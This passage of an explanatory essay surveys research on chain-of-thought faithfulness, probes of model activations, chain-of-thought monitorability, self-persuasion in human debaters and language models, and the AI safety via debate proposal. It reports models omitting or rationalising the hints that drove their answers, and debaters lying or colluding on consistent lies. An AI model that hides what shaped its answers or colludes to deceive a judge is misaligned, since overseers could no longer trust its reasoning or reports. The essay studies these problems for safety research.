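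The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) credits them with showing that biasing features of a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in the model's explanation. It also gives the main result of a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*: models trained to reason at length mentioned a hint in only 25–39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used it.

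Researchers can more easily show that a hint affected a model's answers across many questions than that it affected any one answer, because answers also vary for other reasons. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30% of questions when given a hint, but would have switched to that option on 5% without one. The hint then accounts for roughly 25 of every 30 switches, but researchers can't tell which ones.

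With mention rates this low, a chain of thought that leaves out the hint is only weak evidence that the hint didn't change the answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the hint changed its answer. Suppose also that models mention a hint 30% of the time when it changed their answer and 5% when it didn't. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers the observer's probability only from 0.5 to 0.42.

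The rates differ greatly between models and hints. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% for monitorability when the hint came from a Stanford professor, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which lacked the same reasoning training, scored 43.9%. Newer models may also ignore hints more often. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test less informative. But it argues, as its title suggests, that the test still mostly works.

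Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared three kinds of hint on three small models. The first was an expert's opinion, and the second was a label in the prompt that marked an option as correct. For the third, the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. This third hint, which closely resembles the reversed survey answers in the park, changed the models' answers most often.

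Models can also give unfaithful reasons without being given a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite a 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, for the finding that models sometimes rationalise answers that contradict each other. For example, a model might say yes when one user asks whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when another user asks whether B is longer than A, giving plausible reasons each time. If the model leans towards yes on such questions, neither set of reasons mentions it.

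*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that Turpin and colleagues refuted a simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the reasoning text, but asks why anyone would have expected this to be true of language models. It isn't true of people either. Someone who explains why she thinks the streets are wet doesn't list everything that inclined her to think so. Still, an influence that changed the answer matters more to a reader than one that merely contributed to it, and the hint test checks for influences that changed the answer.

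### When the answer becomes readable

Several studies from 2026 compare a model's chain of thought with its activations, to see whether the model has an answer before the text reaches one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answering multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: using a probe trained on the activations so far, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

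On fairly easy questions, which mostly tested recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose, with 0 meaning they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, compared with 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

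Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident internally but writes as if it were still working. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the phrase "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. However, early confidence doesn't always predict the final answer. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one answer had risen to 90% before the model took into account that the question was about a newer version of the language. Both the text and the probe then switched to another answer.

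Forced answers have a similar limitation. A student who answers correctly when her teacher interrupts her may have already known the answer, or may have worked it out when asked.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question and took measurements before the models had written any reasoning. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" higher than a randomly chosen question it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance.

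| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sentences about sport are plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the model's accuracy most. Probes on the other four models were also weak on this task, scoring between 0.69 and 0.78. One would expect this if models work out those answers partly in the text, as people do with long multiplication.

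But the text may matter even when a probe can predict the answer in advance. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, and in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed its answer no more than 20% of the time. Gemma 2 9B, however, changed 52% of its answers about sport, despite a probe score of 0.956. When the researchers instead substituted misleading reasoning that appeared to be the model's own, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though reasoning had helped least on that task.

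A probe that predicts a model's answer before the model reasons may not have detected a decision. It could be picking up features of the question that will later lead the model's reasoning to that answer, just as a court reporter may be able to tell from the charges how a judge will rule before the judge has begun to think about the case. To test whether the activations influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed them in the direction the probe had associated with the opposite answer. The models changed their answers more often than when the researchers pushed by the same amount in an unrelated direction, and often supported the new answer with false claims. In one example, a model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

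Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when models had to decide whether to use a software tool. A probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 before any reasoning, and shifting the model's activations changed the decision in up to 79% of cases. In one test, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100.

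These experiments are good evidence that a model can produce reasons for an answer imposed on it. They are weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason, because both groups of researchers kept intervening while the model wrote its reasoning. The intervention could have changed each step of the reasoning, rather than a decision the model had already made.

When a probe finds an answer in a model's activations just before the model writes it, the probe may be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's activations must contain information about the next word it will write. They looked at points where a model was about to mention a wrong option while reasoning, and trained one probe to predict that option and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B on an artificial reasoning task,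 the probe for the next option was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance).

This objection counts less against Cox and colleagues, because their models were about to begin reasoning, not to name an answer. Han and colleagues also found a counterexample when they used a different model, the kind of general-knowledge question Boppana and colleagues had used, and a probe that could read all the reasoning so far. The final answer was then much easier to read than the option the model would mention next. Because the model, task and probe had all changed, Han and colleagues couldn't tell which change made the difference.

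The timing also varies with the kind of decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that had to choose an action or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still predicted the choice no better than someone could from the text alone, with scores between 0.64 and 0.68. At the end, the probe scored 0.976. In this case, the model had not decided before it began to write.

### Tasks that need reasoning

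METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that researchers have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint tests. METR focuses on whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, even if it omits some of what influenced the answer. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that a model uses to remember and plan, instead of as a story about its thinking. A model can accept an answer suggested by a professor without writing anything down, but it may need the scratchpad to use a more complicated clue.

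METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using one.

This greatly changes what an observer can infer when the text contains no sign of a clue. In the earlier example, models mentioned such hints only 30% of the time, so silence about a hint lowered the observer's probability that it had changed the answer only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.42. If the text reveals the use of a complicated clue 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.02/0.95, and the probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.02.

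Other results fit METR's argument. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models ignored hints most often on algebra problems and were much more likely to follow them on common-sense questions. Cox and colleagues had the most trouble predicting answers to logic problems, and Boppana and colleagues found the closest match between text and activations on hard science questions. But when a user asks for an argument about free will or a tax proposal, a capable model can probably take a side without working anything out, so its reasons may show little about how it came to that side.

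Even when a model needs to reason to reach its answer, its written reasoning may omit something important. Mirtaheri and Belkin examined cases in which the chain of thought never mentioned the hint, and trained a probe to identify the hinted option from the model's activations. The probe succeeded at the beginning of the reasoning, did no better than chance in the middle, and succeeded again near the end. They also trained probes to detect answers driven by the hint. Before the reasoning began, these were about as accurate as a language model that had read all of it, and after it ended they were more accurate. But the hinted option could often be identified even when the model had resisted the hint, so its presence in the activations doesn't by itself show that it affected the answer.

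Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) acknowledges that the new flagship model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6's.

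## Does arguing for a position change what the arguer believes?

Writing an argument may change the author's mind before anyone reads it. If a coin toss decided that the law student would argue for the driver, her argument is no evidence of whether she thought the streets were wet before she wrote it. But if writing it persuaded her, the argument is some evidence of what she thinks now.

### Debaters with assigned sides

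Debating competitions are a good place to test whether arguing for a position changes beliefs, because organisers assign sides at random. Any difference in belief between the two sides afterwards must come from the assignment or from chance. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied four international tournaments, two in person and two online. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions, the proposals under debate. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, then debated for about an hour.

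One motion expressed regret that the EU had introduced freedom of movement. Just before each debate, and again just after it, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters:

- how likely a factual statement was to be true, when its truth would help one side (for example, that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought Europe's open-border area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK);
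- how likely the side supporting the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms;
- how to divide some money between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion.

The second question left out the debater's own room, so that confidence in their own speaking wouldn't be mistaken for confidence in their side's case. The table shows how much more the debaters who argued for a motion favoured it than those who argued against it did. A dash means the researchers didn't ask that question.

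| Measure | Before they knew the motion | After preparing | After the debate | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Confidence in the case (percentage points) | – | 5.9 | 7.9 | – |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |

The next-day figure and the post-debate figure for confidence come only from the online tournaments. Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to make the two sides differ in their factual beliefs and confidence. The gap in donations was not statistically significant before the debate, but it was afterwards.

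Debaters had a financial reason to answer the first two questions honestly. Schwardmann and colleagues used the scoring rule from the earlier example of a woman reporting her credence in rain, except that a more accurate answer earned a better chance of a prize instead of more money. But under this rule, a small exaggeration barely reduces the chance of winning. If everyone had shaded their answers by 3.5 points towards their own side, creating a 7-point gap, each debater's chance of winning would have fallen by about 0.035² = 0.0012. With a €30 prize, that is an expected loss of about 4 cents. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 at the online tournaments didn't narrow the gap in factual beliefs, but it raised the expected cost of this much shading only from under 1 cent to about 6 cents. The tenfold increase therefore gives less assurance that debaters answered sincerely than it seems to.

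The next-day result is better evidence that debaters had really changed their minds. By then, they had taken part in at least one unrelated debate and no longer had to defend the earlier side. The researchers also repeated the factual questions from the first survey, so anyone who wanted to look consistent would have gone back to their original answers. A wish to please the researchers doesn't seem to explain the results either. According to the *Online Appendix for “Self-Persuasion”* (2022), about 19% of those who said what they thought the study was about guessed correctly, and leaving out the people who had guessed made little difference to the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence before the debate.

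After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters at the online tournaments could think of an average of 3.5 arguments for it, up from 2.8. But there was no clear change in the gaps between the sides, though the study could have missed a modest one. The debates did seem to reduce disagreement along political lines. Before debating, people whose politics fitted a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it, and afterwards only 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debaters kept the beliefs that suited their assigned side because they spent the hour defending it, whereas many were arguing against their own politics.

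Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience showed about half as large an effect on factual beliefs as the others, but just as large an effect on confidence. The tournaments' adjudicators, who are experienced debaters themselves, overestimated the effect on factual beliefs by about a third and predicted the effect on confidence almost exactly, so people can evidently know about this bias and still have it.

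These shifts are fairly small, so an observer would learn little from them. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Suppose that 30% of law students think the streets are wet before a coin toss assigns their sides, and that afterwards 33.5% of those who argued for the driver and 26.5% of those who argued against him think so. The side a student argued then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for what she believed before the toss, and about 1.2 for what she believes after arguing. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher marks, so a strong speech may also be slight evidence of belief, as the earlier example of the assigned essay assumed.

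### Essays against one's own view

Psychologists usually study this effect by getting people to argue for something they oppose. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a classic experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did a boring task, and some then agreed, for $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those paid $20 did.

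Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict. Someone who lies for $20 can tell herself that she did it for the money, but someone who lies for $1 has no such excuse, and she can feel better by deciding that the task wasn't so dull after all.

Later researchers varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They reminded some participants that they could decline to write an essay against their own view, and told others to write it. Dissonance theorists expected the first group to change their minds more, because people who are following orders can blame the orders. Many experiments seemed to confirm this, but they were often small. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper asked students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to write in favour of it, with only ten students in each group. They reported a choice effect of *d* = 2.40, where *d*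 is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A typical effect in social psychology is between 0.3 and 0.45.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment, with some improvements, on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They told students that a university committee was considering a policy most students disliked, usually an increase in tuition fees. One group wrote an essay in favour of the policy after a reminder that they could refuse. A second group was told to write the same kind of essay. A third group had a free choice but wrote about something neutral, suggesting other topics for the committee to look into (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*).

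Students who argued for the policy became more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, by about one point on a nine-point scale according to Buttlar and colleagues. But the shift was about the same whether or not the students had a choice. The two groups differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations on every measure, which could easily have been due to chance.

This is a problem for dissonance theory because researchers had used choice to tell dissonance apart from other explanations. If people change their minds just as much when they are following orders, the shift may have nothing to do with excusing their own behaviour. One of two alternatives that Buttlar and colleagues mention is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from what they do, much as an observer would. On this theory, a student who writes in favour of higher fees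 concludes that she can't be so opposed to them.

Self-perception theory doesn't explain the result very well either. If the student judged herself the way Jones and Harris's readers judged the writers of essays on Castro, she would infer much less about her own beliefs from an essay she was told to write than from one she chose to write. So choice should have mattered under this theory too, unless students make as little allowance for instructions as Nalipay's readers in the Philippines did.

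The other alternative is self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by the arguments they come up with. A student writing the essay has to think of reasons for raising fees, and she may find some of them good. She has to do this whether or not she could have refused, so this explanation fits the replication best. It also fits the debaters, who couldn't choose their sides and still came to believe factual claims that favored them. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the share of arguments debaters had thought of for each side accounted for 44% of the shift in their confidence but only 14% of the shift in their factual beliefs. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, and a count of arguments doesn't measure how convincing they were. Still, something besides the balance of arguments probably affects people's factual beliefs.

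Dissonance may still play a part. In the replication, students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote the neutral essay. This doesn't show that the discomfort changed their minds, since writing something they disagreed with could have been unpleasant and persuasive for separate reasons.

Critics have also defended the importance of choice. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data and found that students who *felt* freer changed their attitudes more, whichever group they were in. But the causation could run the other way, since students who had come to favour higher fees may have been more willing to say they had written freely. Other critics suggest that people who constantly "choose" to accept website cookies no longer take being told they have a choice seriously. Sleegers (2024) replies in *When Replication Fails* that the replication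 and the wider literature raise substantial concerns about the method's reliability. Buttlar and colleagues report another reply, that the critics thought of these explanations only after seeing the results.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the essay experiment on GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics, as a control. For the Putin essays, they told the model that it could freely choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then announced an unrelated task and asked it to give its "true perceptions" without basing its answers on the essay. The task was to answer four questions about Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia, each on a seven-point scale.

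The model rated Putin much more favourably after praising him than after writing about statistics (*d* = 2.16), and much less favourably after criticising him (*d* = 1.80). Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are large compared with those in experiments on people. The comparison is misleading, though, because *d* depends on how much the answers in each group vary. People come to an experiment with different opinions of Putin, whereas every run uses the same model. If the runs vary less than people do, a shift of the same number of points produces a larger *d*.

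The shift by itself might mean only that a model tends to continue in the tone of the text already in its context. Lehr and colleagues accepted this and designed a second study to test whether something more was involved. They repeated the experiment 900 times, giving GPT-4o the same supposed choice half the time and ordering it to write a particular essay the other half. They reasoned that having the essay in context should have the same effect in both cases. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

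| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the essays for and against Putin was 1.76 when GPT-4o was told which side to take and 2.32 when it had a supposed choice, so about three quarters of the effect occurred without any choice. The increase with choice was statistically reliable. It wasn't due to better essays, since the result hardly changed when Lehr and colleagues controlled for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin. They argue that choice matters in people because someone who acts freely has to reconcile the act with her idea of herself, and they conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human self.

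This argument relies on an effect that Vaidis and colleagues failed to find in nearly 5,000 participants. If GPT-4o was imitating people, its behavior was closer to what older textbooks describe than to what the replication found. It may have been imitating the textbook descriptions, since its training text presumably included many of them. But a model that has learned how people are supposed to behave in such experiments can behave that way without having a self.

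*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) makes a more basic objection. Lehr and colleagues had treated selfhood and the influence of text in the context as separate hypotheses. Cummins and colleagues reply that everything a model writes depends on its context, including any effect of choice. The two versions of the request used different words, and small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's output. Those other changes can be explained without a self, so Cummins and colleagues see no reason to suppose one here.

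The researchers also repeated the first study three times, with the essay either written by the model, as before, or included in the user's message. The first repeat used the ordinary chat interface, the second used a direct connection to the model, and the third put the whole exchange in a single block of text that labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay every time, whoever had supposedly written it.

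This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have argued for anything, but weaker evidence about choice, because the first study had no version in which the model was following orders. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they present new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. One way to settle the matter would be to vary both whether the model supposedly has a choice and whether it writes the essay itself. If a supposed choice increased the shift only when the model had written the essay, differences in wording would be a poor explanation. If it increased the shift just as much when the user had supplied the essay, the model wouldn't be responding to its own arguing.

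Cummins and colleagues' experiments suggest that GPT-4o didn't persuade itself *by arguing*, but its view of Putin may still have changed. People also change their minds after reading essays by others, and we count those changes as real.

### Models after a debate

Other experiments have measured models' opinions before and after debates. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question over four turns. A third copy, which took no part, rated its agreement on a scale from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. Most of the questions came from a political quiz, but some were about conspiracy theories or nonsense claims, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

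GPT-4's rating moved by an average of 2.5 points. Some of this was noise, since rewording the question alone moved it by 1.1. One Qwen model moved by only 0.3, less than it did when the question was reworded. The smallest Llama model gave almost the same answer each time it was asked before a debate, with a standard deviation of 0.09, but its rating moved by 8.8 points afterward. Since the third copy had not argued for any position, the experiment also shows how far a model's answers can move without self-persuasion.

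Rennard and colleagues also asked 20 people to read debates on 16 of the questions. These readers generally held to their opinions more firmly than the models did, and none moved even one point on abortion rights. They were easier to persuade about misinformation and nonsense, on which few of them would have had settled views.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' views changed after they argued for a position. Two models from different companies each took a side on a moral dilemma or a question about whether to grant a risky request, and tried to convince each other. The researchers asked each model for its view before and after the debate, and gave it a related practical task to see whether its actions had changed too. For example, a task might show whether a model that says it supports veganism picks a vegan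 restaurant. In a second condition, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models' answers or actions changed.

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% |
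| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% |

These changes are much larger than the debaters', but they probably don't come from self-persuasion. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models from different companies often disagreed, so a model that changed its answer may have moved towards its opponent's side. GPT-5 changed its answer more often when another model set out to persuade it than when both argued, which also suggests that a model is influenced mainly by what it reads. To isolate the effect of arguing, researchers would have to assign sides at random, as debating tournaments do, and compare a model that wrote a speech with one that only read it.

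Reading alone also had some effect. After the models read long texts by political thinkers and other public figures, their stated views on political questions changed in 7% to 27% of cases, with Grok 4's changing the most.

The practical tasks are the most interesting part of this work because they show that the effect isn't confined to a model's answers to the question under discussion, which an observer might dismiss as mere talk. After debates, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. In persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated views early on, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Geng and colleagues warn, however, that neither answers nor actions necessarily match what a model represents internally, which they didn't measure.

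### Shifts that last and shifts that don't

Geng and colleagues define a shift in belief as the difference between two probabilities. The first, *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to question *x* with nothing else in its context. The second, *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), is the probability of the same answer after context *c* has built up. A conversation can make the second very different from the first, but it leaves the first unchanged because it doesn't alter the model's weights. If a user closes the conversation in which GPT-4o praised Putin and opens a new one, the model is as likely to criticise him as before.

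People have no such reset after arguing for a position. Some of the effect on debaters' factual beliefs was still there the next day. How long it lasts after that is unknown, because the researchers couldn't contact the debaters once the tournaments were over.

A model's shift can outlast a conversation in two ways. Some assistants now have a memory that carries text between conversations, so an old essay, or a summary of it, may keep influencing the answers while it stays in memory. A developer could also train a model on essays for one side, which would change its weights. The effect could then be much deeper, as it often was when Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims by training instead of prompting.

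There is good reason to count a shift produced by training as a change in what the model believes, if it has beliefs at all, because the shift appears in new conversations with users who have never seen the essays. The case is weaker for a shift that ends with the conversation, though not because the shift is brief. If a man who forgets each day's events overnight changes his mind at noon, most people would say that he believed something different that afternoon.

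A model can take part in many conversations at once. GPT-4o may have just praised Putin in one conversation and rate him highly there, while in another it has just criticised him and rates him badly. If both shifts were changes in what GPT-4o believes, it would hold two opposite opinions of Putin at the same time, and a third in every conversation that hadn't mentioned him. It makes more sense to say that its belief, if it has one, is whatever it brings to all these conversations, and that each essay changed only how the assistant in that conversation went on to speak and act. Someone who thinks of the assistant in each conversation as a separate character could say that the character changed its mind, but would then need the kinds of evidence described earlier, such as whether it stands by the new view when challenged and uses it in other reasoning.

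For a user, the temporary shift may matter more than the lasting belief. If he has a model write the driver's case and then asks what it really thinks about the streets, the essay may influence the answer, even if he tells the model to ignore it. He can avoid this by asking in a new conversation with memory switched off. The law student's friends can't do the same with her, so to learn her original view, they would have had to ask before she started writing.

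## Do debate and persuasion protocols depend on what the arguers believe?

The law student's friends want to know what she believes, but whoever decides the driver's case only needs to know whether the streets were wet. A judge who hears both sides may be able to work that out without knowing what either arguer believes. Some AI safety researchers are relying on this because they want to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer unaided, and they can't assume the systems will be honest.

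### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play the following game:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
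5. The winner gains as much reward as the loser loses.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, which improves by competing with itself. After training, developers can stop the game at step 2 and use the model's answer, which it should by then be able to defend.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test for each kind of question. If it holds, a debater does best by giving the true answer, because its opponent would expose a false one. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

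A small version of one of their examples shows why the debaters need not be sincere. Suppose the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check many. Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16.
2. Bob challenges the 3. Alice says there is 1 prime from 9 to 12 and there are 2 from 13 to 16.
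3. Bob challenges the 2. Alice says there is 1 prime in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16.
4. Bob challenges the count for 15–16. Alice says that 15 is prime.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice's counts have to add up to her total, so a false total forces her to give a false count at every stage. With a range of a million numbers, Bob would need only about 20 challenges. Alice may have cheated or miscounted, and Bob may have cared only about the reward. The judge checks some sums and one number, and doesn't have to trust either of them to be honest. But the judge depends on Bob's ability to find the false count.

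Irving and colleagues prove an idealised version of this. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question *q* after she states *x* and Bob replies *y*. In a debate of two statements, Alice can guarantee a win if some *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y* Bob could choose. The judge reads only one *x* and one *y*, but the result of best play depends on all the possible statements and replies. With longer debates, a judge with modest computing power can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power and always play their best. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the question, however long the computer takes. The proof concerns which statements win, so it doesn't depend on what the debaters believe.

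The debaters in their one experiment were search programs, which few people would credit with beliefs. Each program tried out thousands of possible continuations before every move. The debaters could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One debater had to claim the correct digit and the other a wrong one. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the correct debater won on 88.9% of images if the other had to name its digit in advance, but on only 74.4% if the other could change its claim during the game.

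The rules can even penalise sincerity. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead realised that Hawaii was better than either and said so, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. The game is meant to train debaters to start with the best answer.

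### Defending a falsehood one believes

In ordinary English, people lie when they say something they believe is false. The debate proposal needs a broader sense, in which a debater lies when it defends a false answer, even sincerely, but not when it defends a true answer it disbelieves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call the person defending the correct answer the honest debater, but report that in at least one debate this person deliberately said something false, thinking it would help them win.

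*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the central assumption differently, as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying. This wording is even more ambiguous, because "telling the truth" could mean saying what one thinks, which is easy, or giving a true answer, which can be as hard as finding that answer. It also raises the question of whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

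Suppose both debaters are copies of a model that classifies 15 as prime. Both will say that there are 7 primes up to 16. If they argue only for what they believe, neither will challenge this count, and the judge will hear them agree on a wrong answer. A debater that argued only to win might challenge the count anyway and find that the challenge succeeded. In this case the protocol works better with a debater that will argue against its own belief.

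For the same reason, it would be bad for debate if believing a position made a debater more persuasive. The advantage would go to whichever position the debater believed, even if it was false. For debate to work, the truth has to be easier to defend whatever the debaters believe. Carro and colleagues' earlier debates between models hinted at an advantage from belief, though the side a model believed may have been easier to defend anyway.

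Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but they had no prior definition of honesty and worried that the debaters might agree on a consistent set of lies. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover. Results with truth probes suggest this expectation was optimistic. Even if the method worked, it would only expose a debater that knew its answer was false, so an opponent would still have to refute sincere mistakes.

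### What partisans can tell a judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Bottom Line* describes a clever arguer who works for the owner of one of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in his client's box, and then fills the space above with reasons. However good these reasons are, they didn't determine his conclusion, which would have been the same if the diamond had been in the other box.

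An arguer's reasons may still be evidence for somebody else. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers how a listener should allow for an arguer's selection of what to report. Suppose ten residents have signed statements about whether the road was wet at dawn, and each was independently right with a probability of 0.7. The driver's lawyer reads out four statements that it was wet. If the judge thinks these are the only statements, the likelihood ratio for a wet road is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.97.

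But suppose the judge knows that there were ten statements and that the lawyer would have read out every helpful one. Then the other six must have said that the road was dry. The ratio is now (0.7/0.3)⁴⁻⁶, or about 0.18, and the probability falls to 0.16. For either calculation, the judge needs to know how the lawyer chose the statements, but not what the lawyer believes about the road.

A judge who doesn't know how many statements there were can still reach the right probability if the opposing lawyer reads out the other six. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when this kind of competition is enough in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, interested parties can withhold information but can't falsify it. If the decision-maker knows what a party wants and what it could have disclosed, competition may be unnecessary, because the decision-maker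 can treat silence as a sign that the missing information is unfavourable. Competition doesn't always help a less sophisticated decision-maker, since two parties may both benefit from hiding the same fact, but it can make up for the lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Two debaters competing for one reward have opposed interests, so each has a reason to reveal any fact that would hurt the other. But a debater can do this only if it knows the fact and sees that it matters. Michael and colleagues suggest that using identical models for both debaters may solve the problem of unequal skill and resources, which critics of adversarial trials complain about. Using identical models doesn't help when neither debater knows the relevant fact.

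### Premises the judge cannot check

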